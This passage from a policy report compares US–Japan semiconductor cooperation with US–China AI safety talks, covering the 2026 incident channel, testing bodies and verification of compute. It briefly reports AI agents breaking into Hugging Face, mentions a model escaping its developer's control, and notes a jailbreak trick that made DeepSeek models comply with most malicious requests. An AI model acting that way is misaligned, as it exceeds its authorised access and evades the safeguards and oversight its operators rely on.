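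The council kept a common target by dropping its promise that total emissions would fall. The new goal was easier for a growing industry to accept, but members could meet it and still emit more in total if the wafer area they processed grew by more than about 43 percent.

### A hazard inside the plants

The council's agenda covered both worker health and the environment from the beginning, and American chipmakers already knew of a serious health problem. Their plants used solvents called ethylene glycol ethers in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that transfers circuit patterns onto a wafer. Three industry-funded American studies linked work in chip plants to miscarriage.

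| Study | Whom it covered | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pastides, Calabrese and colleagues (1988), University of Massachusetts | Workers at a Digital Equipment plant | Miscarriage in 38.9 percent of pregnancies in one production area and 31.3 percent in another, against 17.8 percent among unexposed women |
| Schenker, Gold and colleagues (1995), University of California, Davis | Women at 14 SIA companies | Risk about 40 percent higher for women in fabrication rooms |
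| Correa, Gray and colleagues (1996), Johns Hopkins University | 1,150 pregnancies among workers and workers' wives at two IBM plants | Risk 2.8 times as high for women with the most potential exposure to glycol ethers |

The first study was too small to be conclusive, because its two high figures came from 18 and 16 pregnancies, and it could not identify which chemical was responsible. The other two were much larger, and both pointed to glycol ethers. The California researchers looked back at past pregnancies and also followed a group of women forward, testing their urine daily to detect early losses they might not have noticed. The result for past pregnancies was just short of statistical significance for fabrication workers as a whole, but it was clear for those who worked with photoresist and etching. The Johns Hopkins team relied on interviews, so its subjects may have remembered some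 pregnancies better than others. Still, the risk rose with exposure, and animal experiments had already shown that these solvents could harm reproduction, so the evidence was strong enough to act on.

After the main results of the two larger studies became public in 1992, IBM and other American chipmakers replaced the most harmful glycol ethers over the next few years. Chipmakers elsewhere, including in Asia, could read about the studies in newspapers and medical journals. But a 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, *American Chipmakers Had a Toxic Problem. Then They Outsourced It*, reported that women in South Korean plants were potentially exposed to the same chemicals until at least 2015. Kim, Kim and Lim (2015), in *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, found raised rates of miscarriage among young women in the South Korean industry. They used health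 insurance records, which could not show what the women had been exposed to, so glycol ethers are a plausible but unproven cause.

The council had South Korean members from its first meeting and could have made this substitution a common goal, as it did with PFCs. As late as November 2014, its environment, safety and health committee could not agree on a plan for new health and safety work. By June 2026, 34 years after the American findings became public, five of the six regional associations were giving the council combined safety and health data, and it planned to present the 2025 results that October.

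The most likely reason for the difference is that information about sick workers can expose a company to lawsuits, over a miscarriage for example, while hardly anyone can sue a chipmaker over escaped gas. PFC emissions also harmed people everywhere, so several governments took an interest, whereas the harm from a solvent stayed in the plant that used it. The PFC pledge shows that rivals could cooperate against a hazard when they expected regulation and could hide their individual figures in a total. A total is much less useful for protecting workers, who need to know about the chemicals in their own plant.

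### The council in 2026

The council held its 30th meeting in Geneva on 11 June 2026. Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese delegation, and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, led the American one. All six delegations approved a joint statement, World Semiconductor Council (2026), which committed them to further cuts in PFC emissions. They aim to raise the "reduction rate" from 82.6 percent in 2022 to 85 percent in 2030. If that rate is the share of emissions that companies prevent, the share that escapes would fall from 17.4 to 15 percent, or by about one-seventh. The six associations also asked governments to restore a lapsed ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions and to act against counterfeit chips.

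They have made less progress on subsidies. In 2017 the governments adopted guidelines, written by the council, under which support for chipmakers should be open to scrutiny and not distort trade, and then began to exchange information on individual programmes. The council and the governments reviewed 42 programmes in two rounds and started on another 12 in 2023, which they discussed at workshops in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025. The governments had not planned a similar workshop for their October 2026 meeting in Sapporo. They disagreed about what counts as a support programme, much as the United States and Japan had once disagreed about what counts as a foreign chip. The council said that only the governments could resolve this.

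The statement does not mention export controls, although the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and these restrictions affect many of the companies represented at the meeting. Its closest reference is a remark that government policies have in some cases made supply chains more vulnerable. All six delegations had to accept the text, and the Chinese and American executives probably could not have agreed on any sentence about export controls.

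## How do AI rivals cooperate on safety today?

When American and Chinese officials began their AI talks in New York in September 2026, they too left export controls off the agenda. Within a week, their governments had announced a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. By early December, neither had publicly explained what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert. AI companies and testing institutes share more than the governments do, but rarely with anyone on the other side of the US–China rivalry.

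### Geneva and Lima

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Chinese officials saw it as another way to steady relations, as climate talks had been, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks. In August 2024 China announced a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted, but the two sides had not held it when President Biden left office.

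The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its staffing. Diplomats and White House generalists ran it, and neither country had an institution that could both test advanced models and decide what to do about them. This explanation is plausible, though a new president with a different AI policy might have dropped a well-staffed channel too.

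In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The agreement was a promise without verification, because neither country lets the other inspect the inner workings of its nuclear command.

Unofficial contacts lasted longer than official ones. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing kept up a dialogue on AI and national security, which Brookings (2026) attributes to "mutual interest, not mutual trust".

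### Talks inside a trade negotiation

Official talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue. Washington issued no matching statement at the time.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for the first session on 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

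Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. This put AI on the agenda of senior officials who were already meeting regularly. It also tied the dialogue to a trade truce that the two sides have extended only until 10 January 2027.

The price checks of 1986 also came out of a trade negotiation, but they dealt directly with what was in dispute. In New York, the officials set aside their main technology dispute and discussed dangers that both countries faced. That made a first agreement easier, but it also meant the Americans could not offer the concession China wanted most in return for stricter terms.

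### The incident channel

Both governments announced the results after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost the same.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
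| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". This difference doesn't matter, because both terms refer to the same technology. The chip negotiators of 1986 had a more serious problem, because both sides used the word "foreign" but later counted different things as foreign.

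The word "incident" could cause the same trouble, since the White House did not define it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear how serious an incident had to be to require notification, or what kind of notification each side would give. Bessent had proposed a threat to national security as the threshold, but neither government repeated this in its statement.

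In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers from China and elsewhere publish AI models. American officials could have seen this as a crime against a private company, a national security event, or a loss of control that China needed to hear about at once. They could not have known from the September statements alone whether to use the channel.

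The two governments also have not said what a country should do when it receives an alert. It might have to reply within hours, keep the information secret or help stop the incident, or it might have no duties.

Earlier lines of communication between the US and China have not always worked. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new channel could work without strategic trust because it rests on weaknesses both countries share. He thought it would need designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. The governments have announced none of these.

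The White House has also set a limit on where the talks may lead. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public sign that AI officials held a separate round of talks in November, although both governments had promised one. On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

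Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which covers far more than AI. China was more specific about trade. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), its Commerce Ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new body that negotiates tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

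The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange, or held a round without announcing it. Either way, they have published nothing to suggest that officials have worked out the channel's details. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent did report one agreement on AI from Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would rule out a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, but the second might allow it. Both go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Both would be hard to verify, because a commander could approve an AI's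 choices without really examining them and still count as involved.

### Who would handle an alert?

Any official who received an alert would need to understand what had gone wrong with a model and have the authority to act. The Asia Society argues that in both countries the people with the expertise and the people with the authority work in different places.

In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it cannot block a release. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for now. The Treasury leads the talks with China and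 has the president's confidence, but it has little experience with AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's staff is small.

China divides AI safety work among ministries, security agencies and newer technical bodies, and has no evaluator with clear authority. An American tester would therefore have trouble identifying a counterpart.

Secrecy is another obstacle. In June 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a classified test of how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies may give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The test is secret because its thresholds could reveal which cyberattacks American forces can carry out or defend against. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, but his officials could hardly share this test.

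### Disputes over chips and models

The two governments went on taking measures against each other's AI industries while they talked.

| Date in 2026 | Cooperation | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation |
| 20 September | First AI dialogue in New York | |
| 25–26 September | Incident channel announced | |
| 16 October | | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
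| 16 November | | US further restricts Chinese access to AI chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless".

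November's chip restrictions cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced American chip China could buy, under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

China's proposed controls cover technology for AI models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in October that the draft would restrict some overseas deployment of models, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology that companies have already made public. These controls could hinder safety work if a Chinese company needed permission to send an unreleased model to foreign testers.

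None of this stopped the talks. The New York session took place twelve days after the distillation accusation, and the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new chip restrictions. American and Japanese engineers had likewise set up their joint packaging committee while some of the 1987 tariffs were still in force.

But techno-nationalism probably limited what the governments agreed to. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. China has objected to safety measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China considers America's "zero sum" attitude the main problem, though he still expected cooperation on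 some common interests.

### Companies, institutes and standards

Companies had no announced role in the September agreement, although they would usually be the first to know of an incident. The Americans had reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but neither government has announced that the laboratories will do so.

American companies already share such information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities.

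The Forum also passes on some results of secret government work. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic and the agency then developed a filter for dangerous conversations, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Forum. American companies can use what Anthropic learned from the tests without seeing the classified information behind them. The same method might one day suit a Chinese company, since China also lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks of AI.

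On 29 September, three days after the incident channel became public, American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what those standards require.

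The accord may matter to China even though no Chinese company signed it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Outside audits could address part of that concern if the auditors publish findings that Chinese officials can read.

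Chinese companies have made similar promises separately. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, promising among other things to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about them. One set of promises covers companies from both countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risks and not to release a model that exceeded them. But each company sets its own limits, and the promises don't require companies to share data with each other.

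Government testing institutes cooperate without China. In 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested the same models together to find out how much their testing methods affect the results. China was not a founding member, and it set up its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in 2025.

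American and Chinese experts both sit on the AI committee run by ISO and IEC, two international organisations that set voluntary standards for many industries. In 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. An auditor can certify a company in either country against this standard. But it does not explain how to measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or when the result should stop a release.

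| Arrangement | Who takes part | Both American and Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The two governments | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | American AI companies | No |
| CAISI's testing agreements | US government and American companies | No |
| White House accord | US government and American companies | No |
| Chinese safety commitments | Chinese companies | No |
| Seoul commitments | Companies from several countries | Yes |
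| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | No |
| ISO and IEC committee | National standards bodies | Yes |

Information about actual dangers therefore passes mostly between American companies, or between them and their government. The arrangements that include both countries are general promises, voluntary standards and a channel that still has no rules.

### What can rivals check about each other?

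Models are easiest to check when a company publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because anyone can then download and test them without the developer's help. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. It reported that when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Other countries could learn from the test and repeat it. But the Asia Society notes that such assessments are sometimes politicised, which makes CAISI an awkward partner for Chinese officials.

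Most of the leading American models are closed, so outsiders can only send them questions and study the answers. This does not show how a company trained its models or what its unreleased ones can do. American companies face a similar limit in the distillation dispute, because they can see suspicious accounts sending millions of questions but not what the people behind them did with the answers.

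Computing power is harder to hide, because large data centres need a lot of electricity and their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Suppose analysts estimate that a site has 100 megawatts for its computers, and that each AI chip, with its share of the other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts. The site could then hold about 71,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site could carry out about 220 trillion trillion operations in 90 days. That is 22 times the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

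The calculation gives only an upper limit, because the same chips could have spent those 90 days answering customers' questions, and the building would look much the same from above. Analysts could also misjudge which chips are inside or miss a smaller site.

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need some access to them. One method under study is to record samples of the data passing between chips and seal them with a digital fingerprint. The owner declares what the chips were doing, and inspectors later repeat part of the declared calculation on computers both sides trust. If the results do not match the fingerprint, the declaration was false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely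 on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concluded that states could eventually combine these to check large-scale AI work without exposing its secrets, but that many of the devices had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

Distrust could block such devices even if they work. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American lawmakers called for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that the chips had one. Beijing could see a feature that lets Washington locate a chip as a way to spy or to switch the chip off. Chinese officials would have more reason to accept a device that both countries had designed and could take apart.

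Incidents are harder to check than models or computing power. A rival may notice an attack on its own networks, but it is unlikely to learn about a model that escaped its developer's control inside a private laboratory and was then shut down by engineers. In such cases, the incident channel depends on companies telling their own government about the problem and that government choosing to report it.

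## What made chip cooperation possible, and does AI have the same conditions?

A government could hide many AI incidents from its rival, so the US–China incident channel will work only if each side has its own reasons to use it. Japan opened its chipmakers' accounts in 1986 because the United States was threatening duties and sanctions. Two years later, engineers set up a joint committee on chip packages without being threatened. Chip cooperation therefore had more than one cause, and some of those causes are missing between the United States and China.

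### Japan's dependence on the United States

Japan relied on American forces for protection and on American customers to buy a large share of its exports. If that dependence produced the chip agreements, Japan should have conceded less as the dependence declined.

In *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining* (1999), the political scientist Leonard Schoppa compared how much the United States and Japan each relied on selling to the other.

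| Year | Stage of the chip dispute | Japan's exports to the US, share of Japan's GDP | US exports to Japan, share of US GDP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | American companies file their trade cases | 4.2 percent | 0.48 percent | 8.8 |
| 1991 | Japan openly accepts the 20 percent target | 2.3 percent | 0.71 percent | 3.2 |
| 1995 | The year before Japan refuses any target | 2.0 percent | 0.74 percent | 2.7 |

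Japan's relative dependence was higher in 1985 than in any other year from 1970 to 1995, which helps explain why it conceded the following summer. But most of the decline in dependence came before 1991, when Japan still accepted a numerical target. Dependence changed little after that, yet Japan refused any target in 1996.

Schoppa found a similar pattern in other trade disputes. American pressure showed no sign of weakening up to 1992, then largely failed under President Clinton, whether he wanted sales targets, new rules or a more generous Japanese budget. Schoppa attributes this to a change in how Japanese officials saw the relationship. The officials who ran the ministries in the 1980s had begun their careers during the American occupation and thought of Japan as the junior partner. Then the Cold War ended, younger officials took over, and new world trade rules made one-sided American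 sanctions look illegitimate.

Japanese officials had also lost trust in American negotiators because they felt Washington had turned the vague "expectation" of 1986 into a guarantee. In 1994 the Clinton administration treated Japanese carmakers' voluntary plans to buy American parts the same way, and Japanese officials repeatedly cited the episode as proof that they could not trust Americans with numbers.

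Schoppa relied heavily on interviews with these officials, who may have preferred to attribute their resistance to principle. The changes he describes also happened close together, so he could not measure the effect of each. But those changes fit the timing better than the trade figures do. He knew of no case before the end of the Cold War in which the United States threatened to weaken the alliance to win a trade concession. American protection seems to have made Japanese officials more deferential without anyone having to threaten to withdraw it.

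China has never been America's junior partner, and each country can now hurt the other. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* identifies advanced chips as China's main weakness and rare earth minerals as America's. Zhang writes in *The U.S.-China Trade War and the Tariff Weapon* that the first Trump administration's tariffs on China harmed American businesses and consumers without giving the administration the leverage it had hoped for. Washington is therefore unlikely to be able to force Chinese AI companies to open their records, as it forced Japanese chipmakers to do. A bargain in which both sides open the same records is more plausible.

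### Foreign pressure with support at home

Schoppa (1993), in *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, asked why foreign pressure, which the Japanese call *gaiatsu*, worked on some issues and not on others. He studied the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks in which the United States pressed Japan to change its domestic economic policies, and found that pressure could succeed in two ways. It could bring more people into a decision that a small group had controlled, which helped if people outside the group already wanted the change. Or the United States could present its demand as a solution to a problem Japan already recognised.

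Schoppa's theory fits the chip record well, though his study was not about chips. The price checks had little support in Japan. Irwin reports that the EIAJ felt MITI had abandoned it by signing the 1986 agreement, which may be why companies were slow to obey. Export controls had more support. Japanese officials already saw the Soviet Union as a threat, so they strengthened the law within months of the Toshiba Machine affair. Japan also moved quickly to protect chip layouts, because its own companies had valuable layouts that competitors might copy.

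Some evidence suggests that the US and China have similar common ground on AI. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries. They left out international declarations to focus on what each country told its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on some concerns, such as how little users know about the systems they use.

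The overlap may be smaller today. The documents were collected in April 2024, and President Trump has since cancelled the Biden order on AI that supplied much of the American material. Officials who describe a risk in the same words can also disagree about what to do. But China has already acted on one of these concerns, which is better evidence of common ground than similar wording. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. An American proposal on reporting would therefore address a problem Chinese officials already recognise.

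The other route, winning over people outside the ruling group, is much less promising for AI. In the chip dispute, American negotiators could hope for support from Japanese voters and opposition politicians. But a Chinese researcher who publicly backed an American demand would take a serious risk, and an American politician who wanted stricter AI rules would be unlikely to welcome Beijing's endorsement.

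### The rising cost of development

By 1992, a new generation of memory chips could cost about $1 billion to develop. If rising costs drove chipmakers to cooperate, companies with complementary strengths should have formed alliances even without government pressure. Many did. Sun and Fujitsu, for example, began theirs two years before the 1986 agreement. Cost also explains the common standards for 300 mm wafers, because companies didn't want to pay for two sets of machines. It doesn't explain the price checks, which saved chipmakers no money. Cost also did not always outweigh politics, since the number of new alliances fell sharply after the Toshiba Machine affair.

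Advanced AI models are also very expensive, but American and Chinese developers have not built them together to share the expense. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade published by China Focus, notes that neither country's AI companies have a dense network of subsidiaries in the other. The political climate strongly discourages the leading laboratories from developing models jointly, and doing so would make the models more capable but not necessarily safer.

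Sharing the cost of safety tests makes more sense, because both countries need to know whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. But RAND points out that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. A good hacking test might therefore help the country that is behind more than the one that wrote it. Chipmakers had less reason to worry about agreeing on a standard wafer carrier, because it benefited every company that bought one about equally.

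### Buyers who organised

Nationalist trade policy costs some people money, and it should weaken when they organise. American computer makers fit this prediction, though they took more than two years to form an effective lobby. Their stake had been growing. Irwin calculates in his longer study that chips rose from 6.4 percent of the value of their output in 1982 to 15 percent in 1986. American companies with operations in Japan were also cautious about a trade fight. Texas Instruments, the first American company to make chips there, did not want to endanger its business or its political ties.

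But the computer makers wanted cheap chips, and they got rid of the cost reports along with the price floors. Buyers can restrain a trade war without caring whether either side keeps its promises.

In the dispute with China, the strongest commercial opposition has come from companies that sell chips. The SIA, which had demanded action against Japan, warned in 2023 that export controls risked "harming the U.S. semiconductor ecosystem without advancing national security", as China Focus recounts. Intel, Qualcomm and several others were earning more in China than at home. According to Good Authority's *Reportedly, the White House will announce new tariffs this week*, American pressure on China has often been less credible than pressure on other trading partners, partly because not all American companies support sanctions.

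These companies may help keep trade open, but they have little reason to lobby for reports on AI incidents. Banks, hospitals and power companies that rely on AI would benefit more directly from early warnings. But they have many other concerns, and the computer makers organised only after a shortage had made chips much more expensive.

### A rivalry that cooled

Engineers and companies worked together even in the worst years of the rivalry. The number of new alliances peaked in 1986 and 1987, and the packaging committee first met while American tariffs were still in force. The American industry opened SEMATECH and its technology roadmap to foreigners only after it had recovered and Japan's economy had slowed. The calmer 1990s therefore explain why national programmes began to admit foreigners, but not the earlier cooperation.

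Brad Glosserman writes in The Japan Times that six of the world's ten largest chipmakers were Japanese in 1989, but by 2023 none were. Americans stopped fearing Japan partly because it fell behind. The two governments now welcome each other's chip subsidies, which would once have started a trade dispute. Glosserman attributes this change to considerable trust and a shared concern about China.

There is no sign of either change between the United States and China. Waiting for the AI rivalry to ease could mean waiting until one country has clearly lost, and dangerous models might appear well before then.

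### Differences that could break the comparison

American chipmakers lost sales and jobs to dumping, while an AI-assisted biological attack could kill people in both countries. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says both governments worry about terrorists and other groups using AI for biological or cyber attacks. A shared danger gives rivals a better reason to cooperate than the chip dispute did, where a price that helped Japanese sellers hurt American buyers. But each government might still want its rival to be careful while its own companies move fast.

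Governments would also find it harder to learn from experience. Trade officials received new price and sales figures every quarter and could see when a rule was failing. An agreement to prevent a rare catastrophe might look successful for years because nothing had happened yet.

Chip prices were also easier to check than an AI model's abilities. Anyone who bought a chip in Hong Kong knew what it cost. A model's dangerous abilities may appear only when a tester finds the right way to prompt it, so even a company's honest report could be wrong.

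Faster product cycles make this worse. A generation of DRAMs lasted three or four years, and the American price floors were based on costs from about six months earlier. That delay, an eighth to a sixth of a generation, was enough to make the floors far too high. If an AI company replaced its best model every six months, a report with the same delay would describe a model the company had already replaced.

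Military rivalry probably weakens the comparison most. Schoppa borrows the political scientist Alexander Wendt's example that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones, because the British are friends. American officials who checked Fujitsu's accounts learned what its chips cost to make. American inspectors in a Chinese AI laboratory might learn what a future weapon could do, as might Chinese inspectors in California. The United States has also gone further against China than it did against Japan. Paul Nadeau of the Institute of Geoeconomics writes that when the Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022, it no longer thought staying ahead of China was enough and wanted to hold China back. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that an American safety proposal has the same purpose.

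This suspicion matters a great deal for inspections and for any report that could reveal a military weakness, but less for a standard that companies can read and test themselves.

### Does it help that there are so few laboratories?

Andrade argues that AI should be easier to coordinate than trade. He attributes the failure of tariffs and export controls partly to companies finding ways round them. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. He contrasts the 50,000 exporters involved in trade with the roughly two dozen organisations that control the most advanced models. Governments could summon those organisations' chief executives by name. He thinks a rule agreed now would hold but one agreed in five years might not.

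He is probably right that a small group is easier to negotiate with. But the chip record gives less reason to expect a small group to comply. Only a few Japanese companies made DRAMs, and they had worked closely with MITI for years. They still ignored its requests until the United States imposed tariffs. Meanwhile, brokers whom neither government had consulted were carrying chips across borders.

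AI has an equivalent of the brokers. As Andrade acknowledges, once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run it privately and governments may never know. Chinese companies also sell access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. An agreement among two dozen laboratories could cover how they train and test new models, but it would have much less effect on what other people do with models that are already public.

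Andrade also describes the laboratories as closely tied to the state, which is doubtful in the American case. He himself mentions that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company demanded guarantees about its military use. Edelman argues more broadly that private companies invented modern AI with a lot of help from universities, so no government has a monopoly on it.

Two of Andrade's other claims are too strong. He says that companies could not evade an agreed way of measuring dangerous capabilities by rerouting their business, as they did with tariffs. That is true, but they could ignore a voluntary standard. He also calls a channel for reporting incidents "self-enforcing" because neither country wants a disaster in the other, but a government that wants to hear about its rival's accidents may still prefer to hide its own.

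### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear war, the danger that American and Soviet leaders faced, is much closer to an AI catastrophe than a trade loss is. Either country could have started one by accident, and each depended on the other to keep its weapons under control. The United States had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to RAND, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

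It did not do the same for China or Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND attributes the difference largely to American experts having had earlier contact with their Soviet counterparts, but not with Chinese or Pakistani experts. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt more confident of controlling them.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and one of Siddiqui's co-authors, examined such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. Experts can explain the basic idea of a lock in conversation, but helping a rival build a more complex safety system requires sharing sensitive details and practical know-how, and scientists on both sides must already trust each other to do that.

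Many AI safety methods also make models more useful, a problem that the locks did not pose because they didn't make bombs more powerful. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or follow Communist Party ideology. In a few cases, research into how models work internally has also led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than to share technical methods. It concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the methods anyway, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter.

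The two superpowers also agreed in September 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. This agreement is a closer model for the US–China incident channel than anything in the chip dispute, because it covered a danger both governments feared and did not require them to settle their other quarrels.

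| Task in AI safety | Closer precedent | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning a rival about a dangerous incident | The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 | Both sides would suffer from a misunderstanding |
| Explaining a safety method to a rival | US–Soviet sharing of weapon locks | One side gains from the other's safety, provided the method doesn't also strengthen it |
| Agreeing on how to test models | Chip packaging and wafer committees | Engineers on both sides need compatible results |
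| Defining and checking what companies report | The chip agreements of 1986 and 1991 | Private companies hold the data, and definitions can change the answer |

Neither precedent helps much with inspecting a model inside a laboratory. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, but they were looking for large objects they could count.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker recalls that the United States and China also began working together on nuclear science, power and safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States led in every area. The gap in AI is much smaller, so China has less to learn from the United States, which has more to lose by sharing what it knows.

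That cooperation lasted long enough for the two governments to open a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security. Experts from both countries met at the centre in an unofficial capacity in July 2026.

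## How could an AI incident agreement use these lessons?

Unofficial meetings keep experts in touch, but officials need an agreed procedure for when an AI system is already causing harm in both countries. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could become that procedure. The two governments would first have to settle six questions that chip negotiators also faced: what to report, who holds company data, how fast to reply, whether to punish breaches, who takes part, and when the terms expire.

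### What counts, and who decides

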